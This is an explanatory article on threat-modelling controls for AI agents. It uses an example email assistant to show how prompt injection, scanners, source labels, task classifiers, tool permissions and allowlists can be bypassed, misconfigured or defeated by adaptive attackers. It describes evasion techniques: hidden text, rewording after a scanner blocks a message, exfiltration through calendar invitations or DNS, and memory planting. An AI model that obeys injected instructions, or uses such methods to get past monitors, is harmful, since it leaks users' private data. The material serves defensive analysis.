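# What-if analysis of security controls for AI agents: bypass, misconfiguration and adaptive attackers

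## AI agents, their security controls and three ways a control can fail

What-if analysis examines a system's security by supposing that each protective measure in turn has failed and working out what an attacker could then do. Christian Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) reduces this exercise for AI agents to three questions about each control: what if an attacker bypasses it, what if it is misconfigured, and what if the attacker knows about it and adapts? Schneider, who reviews the security of companies' agent systems, asks these questions after the analyst has traced how an attack could travel through the system and chosen controls to stop it, since until then there are no specific controls to question.

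An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading data and calling tools to carry out a user's task. A control is any mechanism meant to prevent, limit or reveal harmful actions by the agent. Agents need controls because they usually act with their user's access rights, so an outsider who steers the agent can do much of what the user can do.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

The loop starts with a task from the user. The model reads the data relevant to the task, plans a step, and issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context, the text the model works from. The model reads the longer context and plans again, repeating this cycle until it produces a final answer.

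The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a retrieved email and the output of a tool all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness to an older one in databases, where text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database engine can never interpret the visitor's text as one. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with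 privileges that someone without them can manipulate it into using on their behalf.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts a precedent from the telephone network. In the 1960s, AT&T sent its control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so a person who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. Changing the tones helped only for a while. The problem ended in the 1980s, when a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel. Nobody has found a way to do the same for language models, whose usefulness depends on letting the text they read change what they do.

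In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data the agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form, in which an attacker with no direct access to the application leaves text where the application is likely to retrieve it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) sets out the parties involved: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no authority to direct the agent. The injection works when text from the outside source steers the agent anyway. The user may not notice, since an attacker can hide the instructions, for instance as white text on a white page.

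### An email assistant and its five controls

An AI assistant might have access to one employee's mailbox and files so that it can summarise messages, read documents and send mail. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send text for the assistant to read. An outsider could email an instruction to find the quarterly profit forecast and send it to an outside address. If the employee then asks for a summary of the day's mail and the assistant obeys the outsider's instruction, it will send the forecast out of the company from the employee's own account.

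In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built nearly this system and invited the public to attack it. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated assistant to send an unauthorised email. The last of the four levels required them to extract a profit forecast from another message. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium, two small models that are now old.

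Five controls protect the example assistant. A content scanner examines each incoming message and blocks those that look like injections. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a scanner of this type, a classifier trained on known injection techniques (Microsoft, 2025).

Source labels mark retrieved text as untrusted. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a marker between its words, or encodes all of it. In each case, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything marked this way.

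The assistant also has a classifier that detects when the assistant departs from its task. One such classifier, Microsoft's TaskTracker, compares the model's internal activations before and after the model processes outside data, and raises an alarm if the difference resembles a change of task. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes another design, AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's visible reasoning and proposed action, and blocks the action if it no longer fits the user's goal.

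Tool permissions determine which functions and files the assistant may use. A session that only summarises mail does not need the sending function. David C relays a stricter rule, that a model processing text from a party should have no more privileges than that party.

The last control is a recipient allowlist with human approval. Code checks the address on every outgoing message against a list and sends the message immediately if the address is listed. Otherwise, the message waits until the employee reviews and approves it. Microsoft's drafting feature in Outlook is stricter because the user must approve and send every message.

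### What each class of control can guarantee

The scanner, the source labels and the task classifier are model-based controls, which means that whether they work depends on the output of a language model or a trained classifier. Code inserts the labels, but they only work if the model takes them into account. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic. They make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.

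Tool permissions and the allowlist are deterministic controls. Ordinary code outside the model enforces them and returns the same result for the same request, even if an attacker has deceived the model. They can therefore provide a guarantee, but only about what their rules cover. For example, the allowlist ensures that no message reaches an unlisted address without approval, but it does not restrict the content of messages to listed addresses.

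*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared the two classes on 13 tasks with two small open-weight models, using 156 attack episodes for each combination of defence and model. The strongest deterministic control was a policy monitor, which checks every tool call against rules before it runs. In this study, the rules allowed only what the task required. With the monitor in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 7.7% of episodes. The smaller model proposed the call in 64% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3%. Every attack that passed was on the same task, in which the agent wrote a false statement into a report it had permission to write.

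The model-based controls were less consistent across the two models. A warning in the prompt cut how often the larger model obeyed the attacker from 86% to 55%, but barely changed the smaller model's rate, from 67% to 65%. With source labels and a detector combined, no attack succeeded on the larger model and 10% succeeded on the smaller. An operator therefore has to measure a model-based control again for each model, whereas they can write down in advance what a monitor will permit. However, the attacks came from a fixed list written without regard to the control under test. The monitor's rules also matched the study's own definition of an authorised action, so its low figures partly reflect how the study was set up.

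Human approval can catch problems that no rule expresses, such as a false report, but it depends on the reviewer's attention. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who must approve many actions get into the habit of approving without reading. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests when fresh. Without a monitor in front of the reviewer, a fully compromised model that kept requesting approval got a severe action approved in every episode when the reviewer tired, and in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer did not. Limiting the model to one approval request per episode lowered the figure to 17.3%. The simulation assumed the reviewer's behavior and did not measure a real reviewer, but it shows how a small chance of error on each request adds up over many requests.

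Google advocates combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. In a passage quoted by the blog Shostack + Friends, the company argues that restrictions in classical software do not account for context and can make an agent much less useful, while a model's own judgement can still be manipulated.

### Bypass, misconfiguration and adaptation

A bypass occurs when a harmful action gets through, or around, a control that is working as configured. Suppose injected text leads the assistant to send a colleague a message with a link to a fake login page. The assistant has permission to send mail and the colleague is on the allowlist, so the message goes out. It also passes the usual checks for forged senders, because it came from the employee's account. An administrator who inspects the settings afterwards will find no errors.

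The remedy is to redesign the control by changing what it covers or where it sits. The company could require approval for every message the assistant writes after reading outside mail, even to listed recipients. This applies taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes so that software can restrict the actions it influences. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a review of this sort cut the average harm from a compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. NVIDIA describes a bypass in coding agents that needs a different redesign. An attacker uses an approved tool to start a forbidden one, where the application's allowlist can't check it. NVIDIA's fix is to enforce the limits in the operating system, where they cover every process however it started.

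Misconfiguration means that a control is absent, switched off, too broad, or set to allow actions when it fails. For example, an administrator might add a free mail provider's whole domain to the allowlist because one customer uses it. Anyone can open an account there, so anyone can now receive the company's files, even though the control's design is sound and its code compares addresses correctly. The remedy is to check the configuration by comparing the settings in force with the intended ones, attempting a forbidden action to confirm that the system refuses it, and stopping the scanner to see whether unscanned mail still gets in.

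Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such gaps by deleting the monitor's rules at random while a compromised model attacked. Average harm was 0.69 with every rule present, 1.62 with 80% of them, 3.21 with 60%, and 10 with none. Adding taint tracking and human approval halved the harm when 80% of the rules remained but made no difference when none did.

In adaptation, an attacker who knows or learns how a control works changes the attack to defeat it. For example, the assistant's scanner stops a message that bluntly orders an AI to forward files. When nothing happens, the attacker writes again, posing as a harried colleague who asks for a confirmation that the reader had promised to send. Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce a winning entry that closely resembles this second message. In their later tests, text classifiers recognised only 60% to 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered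 the sending function. David C warns against blocklists of suspicious phrases because an attacker can always reword the message.

This scanner would pass a configuration check, because it is switched on and correctly set, and it would also pass a test that replays last year's attacks. The operator needs a tester who knows how the control works and is allowed to revise the attack after each failure. Results for Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, show how far a fixed test can mislead. Attacks on it succeed less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the time with the emails from the competition. Those emails were also a fixed list by then, and participants had tuned them against other models, so an attacker working on SecAlign directly would probably succeed more often.

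The categories overlap. An adaptive attacker usually ends up bypassing the control, but may also probe until they find the carelessly broad entry in the allowlist. The categories are still worth separating because the repairs differ. Narrowing that entry fixes the problem permanently, while updating the scanner to detect one more malicious email may work only until the attacker writes another.

### Attack success rate

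Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is carried out. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, with the monitor in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, but the call ran and achieved its purpose in 7.7%.

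It matters just as much what counts as one trial. In the first phase of the email competition, participants made about 371,000 submissions, and some 3,000 of them escaped detection and triggered the right message to the right address. That is less than 1% per attempt. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted teams, asking what share of those who tried a level eventually beat it. On the level that required the profit forecast, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, the results were these:

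| Control | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (content scanner) | 60% |
| Source labels | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 32% |
| All combined | 17% |

Most of the gap between the two measures arises because a team needs to succeed only once. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier and 506 against the judge, though the number varied very widely between teams. The measures also differ slightly in scope, because the figure of under 1% combines results from every level and both models.

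An operator can use the rate per attempt to estimate how many alarms to expect. To judge whether the forecast will leak, the operator needs the rate over a campaign of attempts, which depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The competition did not penalize failed attempts, but a company that logs failed tool calls and responds to them, as David C recommends, may cut a campaign short. The benefit of repeated attempts also varies. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that ten attempts would raise success against labels plus a detector from 21% to 38% on their smaller model and leave it at zero on the larger one.

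### Kerckhoffs's principle

A tester should assume that the attacker knows how an agent's defences are designed, and those defences should still hold. The principle comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, when Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Secrecy may still slow an attacker down, but the operator should not count on it, because vendors publish how their products work and attackers can learn the rest by trial.

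The email assistant's controls differ in how well they satisfy this rule. An attacker who obtains the recipient allowlist learns whom they can reach through the assistant but still cannot add a name to the list. A list of forbidden phrases is nearly useless once it leaks. The random delimiters in Spotlighting work somewhat like a key because the operator can change them at will and knowing the method does not reveal them. A trained classifier has no comparable part for the operator to change, and an attacker with a copy can test messages in private until one passes.

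Abdelnabi and colleagues applied the principle in part. They told participants how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the tool names. Attackers with this information did not always succeed. In the five-week second phase, which used strengthened defences, no submission beat the full set of controls on GPT-4o-mini.

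## Analysis on paper: putting the three questions to every control

What-if analysis comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. People who know a plant ask what would happen if part of it went wrong, then work through the consequences. *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, gives the example of a shut-down valve that fails to close. It also warns operators not to ignore a hazard just because a control is or will be in place.

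### From chemical plants to AI agents

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a related but more detailed method. It began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a new phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "part of" with properties such as flow and pressure. The team then has to find the causes and consequences of each resulting deviation, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow". Studying a medium-sized chemical plant can take about 40 meetings.

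The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is quicker. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guide recommends a team of four to eight people, who brainstorm questions about a whole system or subsystem under headings such as operating errors and equipment malfunction. They list as many questions as they can before answering any, and consult a checklist only when they run out of ideas. A recorder then logs each question with its consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation. In the guide's example, a ship takes on fuel from a tanker and the team asks what happens if the hose ruptures. Fuel would spill and might catch fire. The existing safeguards are hose inspections and a pump that the operator can stop by hand, so the team recommends valves at both ends to cut the supply quickly. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, lists both SWIFT and HAZOP.

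US law requires this kind of analysis at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found that its standards did not specifically cover such process hazards (OSHA, 1992). The resulting rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lets employers choose among what-if analysis, HAZOP and several other methods. With any method, they must examine the consequences of failed controls and update the analysis at least every five years.

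According to NOPSEMA, HAZOP proceeds section by section, so it may miss hazards that arise between sections. A what-if review finds those hazards more readily, but in less detail. Hazards between sections matter a great deal for agents. Schneider describes reviews that approve an assistant's mailbox access, document retrieval, model and tools separately, although an attacker's text can travel through all of them without breaking any single one.

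The questions about bypass and misconfiguration have close equivalents in a chemical plant, where gas may escape by a route that no valve covers, or a maintenance crew may leave an alarm switched off. The question about adaptation is harder to match. The Ministry of Defence's checklist does include vandalism and sabotage, but most of what it covers is accidental, and accidental failures such as corrosion do not adapt to avoid inspection.

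### Schneider's eight steps

The first three steps of Schneider's procedure are for discovery, the next three formalize the findings, and the last two are attempts to break the result.

1. Map the system onto five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. Mark where trusted data meets untrusted data.
2. List every entry point in each zone. Tool responses and retrieved documents count, as well as the user's prompt.
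3. Follow a concrete attack from each entry point through the zones. At each step, ask what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what happens if that control fails.
4. Turn the most serious scenarios into attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps joined by AND and OR.
5. Tag each step in the tree with a risk from a published list, which leads to recommended mitigations.
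6. Choose controls for each step, with the help of a table that links those risks to the requirements of an audit standard.
7. Put the three questions about bypass, misconfiguration and adaptation to each control.
8. Check each type of session for a dangerous combination of capabilities, then compare the whole analysis with a list of architectural layers to find anything it left out.

The seventh step depends on the sixth. The team can't usefully answer "What if someone gets past our filtering?" until it has decided which text the filter reads and what happens to mail when the filter is down.

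A repair is also a control, so the questions apply to it as well. Schneider considers an outside tool whose supplier is compromised after the company has approved the tool. His repair is to store a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the tool's description and check it at every use. The check detects a rewritten description, but it misses a change in what the tool does if the description stays the same. In that case, the company has to rely on its limits on the tool's network access and credentials.

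With this order, a team that already has a scanner in mind may imagine only attacks that a scanner would stop. NOPSEMA advises separating the search for hazards from the assessment of controls, except at the simplest facilities. Schneider similarly wants workshop participants to understand the whole attack before they propose a defence. His third step mixes the two a little, because participants already consider which control would prevent each step of the attack. A team can keep them separate by writing down the attack path first and adding controls on a second pass.

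### Prompts for each question

The three questions are too broad to answer directly, so the analyst needs narrower prompts under each.

To look for a bypass, an analyst can ask whether the data or the action has another route. Schneider gives the example of a tool that cannot contact outside servers but can still leak data through DNS queries, the requests a computer sends to look up an internet address. His fix is to restrict these lookups to the domains the tool needs. The analyst can also ask whether the control reads the same text as the model. An encoded instruction may look like a meaningless string to a scanner even though the model can decode it, so the software should convert text to a standard form and decode common encodings before scanning it.

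The analyst should also ask how an attacker could misuse a legitimate tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Two tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together if one reads passwords and the other can send data out.

HAZOP's guide words also help here. For the email assistant's recipient allowlist, "no" suggests that the address check never runs, and "part of" suggests that it covers the main recipient but ignores anyone copied in. "As well as" suggests that a message reaches a listed colleague and then, through an automatic forwarding rule, someone outside the company. "Other than" suggests that the data leaves through a channel other than email.

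The definition of misconfiguration already suggests questions such as whether the control is switched off or too broad. The analyst should also ask whether an update could change the control and what happens if the control responds too slowly. Changes through updates are easy to miss because each one looks minor, a problem process engineers call creeping change. Before a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, nobody had noticed an increase in fuel leaks, because the leaks counted as low risk. An agent may get a new model, tool or data source several times a year, so the five-year review cycle used for chemical plants would be far too slow. The team should repeat the questions after every such change.

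How well an attacker can adapt depends on what they can learn, how many attempts they get and what feedback they see. An outsider who emails the assistant may receive a reply, a bounced message or nothing, and each gives them a different amount of information. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances, as the email competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues showed. A company that investigates the tenth odd message from one sender may end the attack before it succeeds, though the attacker can open another account.

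### A worksheet for the email assistant

The worksheet below applies the three questions to each of the email assistant's five controls. It extends the Ministry of Defence's log with columns for the assumption that would have to fail, the next control on the attack path, and the evidence. An attack path is the sequence of steps from the attacker's entry point to the harm. Where there is no evidence yet, the evidence column gives a test that would supply it. The competition figures are for teams that tried to extract the profit forecast with GPT-4o-mini as the model.

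| Control and question | Assumption | What if? | Consequence | Next control on the path | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content scanner: bypass | The scanner reads everything the model reads | The instruction is in an attachment that the scanner skips | The instruction reaches the model | Source labels | Test: send harmless marked text by every route | Scan the exact text that the model will receive |
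| Content scanner: misconfiguration | No mail gets in unscanned | The scanner times out and the software lets mail through | Unscanned mail reaches the model | Source labels | Test: stop the scanner and send a message | Hold mail until the scanner responds |
| Content scanner: adaptation | New attacks resemble old ones | The attacker rewords the message after each failure | A reworded instruction reaches the model | Source labels | 60% of competition teams eventually beat a text classifier | Limit attempts per sender and do not rely on the scanner alone |
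| Source labels: bypass | The model ignores instructions in labelled text | The model obeys one anyway | The model plans to send the forecast | Task classifier | 53% of competition teams eventually beat source labels | Reduce what a session can do once it has read outside text |
| Source labels: misconfiguration | Software labels all outside text | An update adds a shared folder without labels | Outside text looks like the company's own | Task classifier, unless it relies on the same labels | Test: inspect the labels on text from every source | Label everything by default and exempt sources individually |
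| Source labels: adaptation | The attacker cannot imitate the delimiters | The assistant reveals its delimiters in a reply | Outside text can pose as trusted text | Task classifier, unless it relies on the same labels | Test: search the assistant's replies for delimiters | Generate new delimiters for every request |
| Task classifier: bypass | A harmful action departs from the user's task | The user asks the assistant to "deal with" the mail, so sending a file seems to fit | The classifier raises no alarm | Tool permissions | Test: use requests as vague as real ones | Ask the user to confirm actions that the request did not mention |
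| Task classifier: misconfiguration | An alarm stops the action | The alarm only writes to a log | The company finds out after the forecast has gone | Tool permissions | Test: trigger an alarm and see whether the action runs | Block the action until someone clears the alarm |
| Task classifier: adaptation | The attacker cannot tune a message against the classifier | Replies reveal which attempts worked | The attacker finds wording that raises no alarm | Tool permissions | 44% of competition teams eventually beat TaskTracker | Investigate repeated alarms and limit feedback |
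| Tool permissions: bypass | Only the sending function can carry data out | A calendar invitation carries it | The forecast leaves without passing the allowlist | None | Test: try to reach an outside test account with each function | Apply the allowlist to every function that reaches outside |
| Tool permissions: misconfiguration | A summarising session cannot send mail | An update gives every session every function | A summarising session can send the forecast | Recipient allowlist | Test: compare each session's functions with the intended list | Refuse to start a session whose functions differ from the list |
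| Tool permissions: adaptation | The model reads the instruction in a session that cannot send | The instruction stays in the mailbox until the employee starts a session that can | The model can act on it | Recipient allowlist | Test: leave a harmless instruction for a later session | Withdraw the sending function once a session has read outside mail |
| Recipient allowlist: bypass | Listed recipients are safe | The attacker can read a listed account | The attacker gets the forecast without anyone's approval | None | The rule permits this, so no test is necessary | Require approval for messages written after reading outside mail |
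| Recipient allowlist: misconfiguration | Each entry covers one trusted address | An entry covers a free mail provider's whole domain | Anyone can open an account and receive files | None | Test: send a harmless message to a new account there | Accept only full addresses |
| Human approval: adaptation | The employee reads every request | The attacker causes a run of harmless requests first | The employee approves the forecast out of habit | None | In a simulation, a reviewer who tired approved a severe action in every episode | Limit the number of requests per session |

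The column for the next control shows which failures no later control would catch. If the scanner fails, four controls remain, at least on paper, but the allowlist is the last control, so the forecast is lost if it fails.

The missing labels on the shared folder could disable more than one control. A task classifier such as TaskTracker has to know which data came from outside. If it gets this information from the labels, one faulty update disables both controls. This is a common-cause failure, in which one weakness or attack defeats several controls at once. A worksheet can hide such failures because each row assumes that the next control still works. The analyst therefore needs to check, for every adjacent pair, whether the same event could disable both.

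### The attack tree and its single points of failure

A worksheet covers one control at a time, while an attack tree shows how the controls combine. Schneider finds that the hardest part is the goal at the top, since a vague goal such as "compromise the agent" leads to vague steps underneath. He recommends writing it as a sentence that names a person, what they want and why. For the email assistant, an outsider who knows an employee's address wants the assistant to send out the profit forecast, so that they can trade on it before publication. The tree looks like this:

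```
GOAL: An outsider obtains the profit forecast
AND
├─ A. The outsider's instruction reaches the model
│    OR
│    ├─ A1. An email gets past the content scanner
│    └─ A2. The text arrives by a route without a scanner
├─ B. The model acts on the instruction
│    AND
│    ├─ B1. The model disregards the source labels
│    └─ B2. The task classifier does not stop it
├─ C. The assistant can read the forecast
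└─ D. The forecast leaves the company
     OR
     ├─ D1. By email
     │    AND
     │    ├─ The session has the sending function
     │    └─ OR
     │         ├─ The outsider can read a listed account
     │         └─ The employee approves an unlisted address
     └─ D2. Through another function that reaches outside
```

The attacker needs all four main branches, so the company could stop this attack by reliably blocking any one of them. But at an OR node, it has to block every alternative. Schneider wants at least two independent controls on each important step and treats a step with only one control as a single point of failure.

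By that standard, D2 is a single point of failure, because only the tool permissions block it. So is the listed account under D1 in any session that can send mail. Branch C has no control at all, since the assistant can open the forecast even when the employee only wants a summary of the day's mail. This gap doesn't appear in any of the worksheet's 15 rows, because each row starts with an existing control. The company could close the branch for most sessions by denying the assistant access to sensitive files until the employee asks for one by name.

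Branches A and B look better protected, since the same message has to get past the scanner, the labels and the classifier. However, multiplying the success rates along such a path can underestimate an attacker's chance of getting through, as the competition results show. If the competition's four defences had failed independently, about 4.5% of teams would have beaten all four, but 17% did. Part of the reason may be that a skilled team is good at beating every defence, but a company that faces a skilled attacker has the same problem.

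### Checking whole sessions

In the last step, Schneider considers what a session can do rather than its individual controls. This step draws on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, in which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal the data. Schneider advises removing one capability from any session that has all three, even if the attack tree shows a control on every step.

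Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises it, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state. For example, an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting a folder changes state without sending anything out.

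The email assistant has all three properties in any session that can send mail. The company could split the assistant's work into two types of session. One would summarise mail from anyone but have no function that communicates outside the company, including the calendar. The other could send mail but would read only documents that the company wrote itself. Neither could read a customer's email and answer it from the company's files, which may be what the employee most wants. For that task, the rule requires human approval, which again depends on the reviewer's attention.

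The check has two weaknesses. First, an agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm, although a diagram that Conffab reproduces labels every such combination "safe". For example, an assistant without access to private data could still read a malicious web page and send colleagues a link to a fake login page. As written, the rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Second, the check treats each session separately. Schneider warns that an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory that affects later sessions. If the summarising session saves notes that the sending session reads, the two together have all three properties again.

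### Mapping controls to the OWASP list and AIUC-1

The published list in Schneider's fifth step is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software security risks. It covers risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. AIUC-1, the audit standard in his sixth step, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and contains about fifty requirements. An accredited auditor issues a certificate that lasts one year, with new tests every quarter. In May 2026, OWASP published a crosswalk, a table that links each risk on its list to the relevant AIUC-1 requirements and vice versa.

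The mapping gives an analyst a second source of ideas. A team that tags branch B of the email assistant's tree as goal hijacking will find six requirements marked as directly relevant in the crosswalk, and may discover a control it had not thought of. The mapping also shows which documents the team should keep for an auditor. The crosswalk lists eight areas where the standard had little or nothing in May, including emergency shutdown of a compromised agent. Schneider reports that the July 2026 version partly filled several of these gaps, for instance by requiring a log of every tool call, but still has no requirement for emergency shutdown.

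The crosswalk states that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". One of the requirements it cites most often is to prevent unauthorised actions by the agent. The first evidence for this is a configuration that shows which services the agent may reach. For the email assistant, it would show the mail server, which the assistant needs, but not that an attacker can read a listed recipient's account. The company could therefore have the right document on file and still lose the forecast through D1.

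Sometimes a requirement addresses the right risk but applies to the wrong thing. The crosswalk links malicious outside tools to a requirement for checks on suppliers, but Schneider found that this requirement covered companies that supply AI models and did not oblige anyone to investigate a tool's author.

A control may also be useful without appearing in the standard. Schneider found no requirement to separate retrieved data from instructions in the prompt, as the assistant's source labels do. He advises teams to record which step in the attack tree justifies such a control, because otherwise someone may remove the control when matching the company's controls to the standard. He also recommends starting from the tree and deriving the audit evidence from it, since a company that starts from the standard may never look for attacks the standard omits.

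### How much the method finds

What-if analysis can only find what its participants think of, according to the Ministry of Defence's guide. The guide adds that oversights are hard to detect afterwards because the method has no formal structure to check the results against. A reader of the worksheet above can judge whether each row makes sense but cannot tell from the worksheet whether a row is missing.

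Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried to estimate how much such a team misses. They studied a clinic service for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Five staff members spent two hours on a SWIFT analysis, and five others in matching jobs spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each step could fail and scores the results. Both groups used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

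The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the other group 72, but fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. Of the 12 risks that the other group rated most serious and wanted to pursue, the SWIFT group had fully identified none and partly identified five. From the overlap, Potts and colleagues estimated that about 190 risks existed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If few of the animals in a second catch carry marks from the first, the population must be large. On that estimate, the two groups together had found somewhat under 60% of the risks. The true share may be lower, because the method assumes that all risks are equally easy to find, and two groups of colleagues will tend to notice the same obvious ones.

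Some of the groups' omissions came from the scope of the diagram and the format of the procedure rather than a lack of imagination. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between the clinic and other services, but the diagram covered only the clinic's own work. The second group raised the problem of patients who misunderstand their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure and left it out of the results. An agent team could make both mistakes. If its system map omits the calendar function, nobody will ask whether an invitation can carry the forecast out. Keeping a list of points that fit no column would take little effort and would guard against the second mistake.

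The study was small, and the unequal time makes it a poor comparison of the two methods. Alan Card, who has promoted SWIFT in healthcare, says in *A new way to figure out what went wrong* that there is no sign that the extra time spent on failure mode analysis gives better results. In *Beyond FMEA*, Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) suggest that organisations can use SWIFT alone or as a first stage that makes slower methods more efficient. Potts and colleagues say more firmly that nobody should rely on either method alone. Their results support using both methods more than using SWIFT alone, since each group found serious problems that the other missed.

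These percentages come from one clinic, and an operator cannot use them to estimate how many failures a team would miss in an AI agent. Schneider recommends his procedure from experience. The 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues that he cites in support of attack trees found that practitioners understand them and consider them useful, but a tree can be easy to understand and still lack a branch. An operator could get a rough estimate for its own agent by repeating the clinic experiment, having two teams analyse the same system separately and then compare their lists. Little overlap would show that the lists are incomplete, but even if they overlapped heavily, both teams could have missed the same failures.

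Even a complete list would contain hypotheses. The analysis can establish from the rule alone that the allowlist permits mail to a listed account, but it cannot show how often a model will ignore its labels or whether the scanner really holds mail when it times out. Four of the worksheet's 15 rows cite measurements, all from other systems or a simulation, and ten contain a test that the company has not yet run.

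## Testing one control at a time and weakening it on purpose

Two kinds of experiment can supply the evidence that the email assistant's worksheet still lacks. In a component test, a tester sends attacks straight to one control and counts how many get through. This mostly addresses the question about bypass. In fault injection, the tester breaks or weakens a control on purpose and observes what the rest of the system then allows, which mostly addresses the question about misconfiguration.

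### Component tests

Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, uses the attack tree to choose which controls to test individually. He selects points where several attack paths meet, because one test covers all of them, and controls that have no other control behind them if they fail. He also selects model-based controls, pairs of controls meant to back each other up, and points where one component passes authority to another.

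In the email assistant, several attack paths depend on the source labels, because emails, attachments and shared documents all need them. Only the tool permissions protect the calendar function. The company should therefore test the source labels and the tool permissions early, even if it thinks of the content scanner first. Where an attacker has to complete several steps, Schneider would test the control that looks weakest, because the path is blocked if even that one holds. A failure is less conclusive, since the attacker still has to complete the other steps.

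Before each test, the tester writes down what the control should do, what access the tester gets and what counts as a failure. The tester then skips every earlier control. To test the task classifier, for example, they send it hostile text directly instead of trying to get an email past the scanner. To test the calendar function, they can use a short script, without a language model, to request an invitation to an outside test account.

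A deterministic control gives the same result every time it receives the same request, so the tester needs many different requests. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which tests agent controls against 32 classes of fault in four domains, therefore reports exact counts without confidence intervals. Its tests also start with the model's planning already compromised, so that the controls don't get credit when the model itself refuses the attacker.

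The tester then adds the result to the attack tree. In Schneider's example, the task classifier lets 15% of attacks through, and the approval screen shows only the assistant's request to email an outside address, not the reason for it. The tester marks both weaknesses and follows the paths forward from them. A route from the attacker's email to the outgoing file that five controls had seemed to block now looks viable. Schneider also labels each control with its level of evidence, from "assumed" to "regression-tested", and repeats the important tests after a change of model, tools or prompt template.

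### What a direct test leaves out

Because the tester starts at the control, the test can't show whether an attacker could get that far, or how later controls would handle an attack that gets past this one. It also misses effects that build up over several steps, such as text that stays in an agent's memory until a later session. Schneider therefore recommends testing the whole path for the most serious branches.

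A control can also pass every direct test yet never check the harmful action. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a control would check from each of several positions. It then runs 15 actions that cover four of the paths, using kernel events as an independent record. The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which programs open files and network connections.

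In one setup, a gateway and the agent's own permission system together checked every tool call. The other eight of the 15 actions, including direct network connections and file writes, took effect without any check. According to the analysis, five of the 15 paths avoid every control outside the kernel, so adding more such controls would not help. The control that Toyoda and colleagues ran inside the kernel detected only seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call, because it did not monitor the relevant operations.

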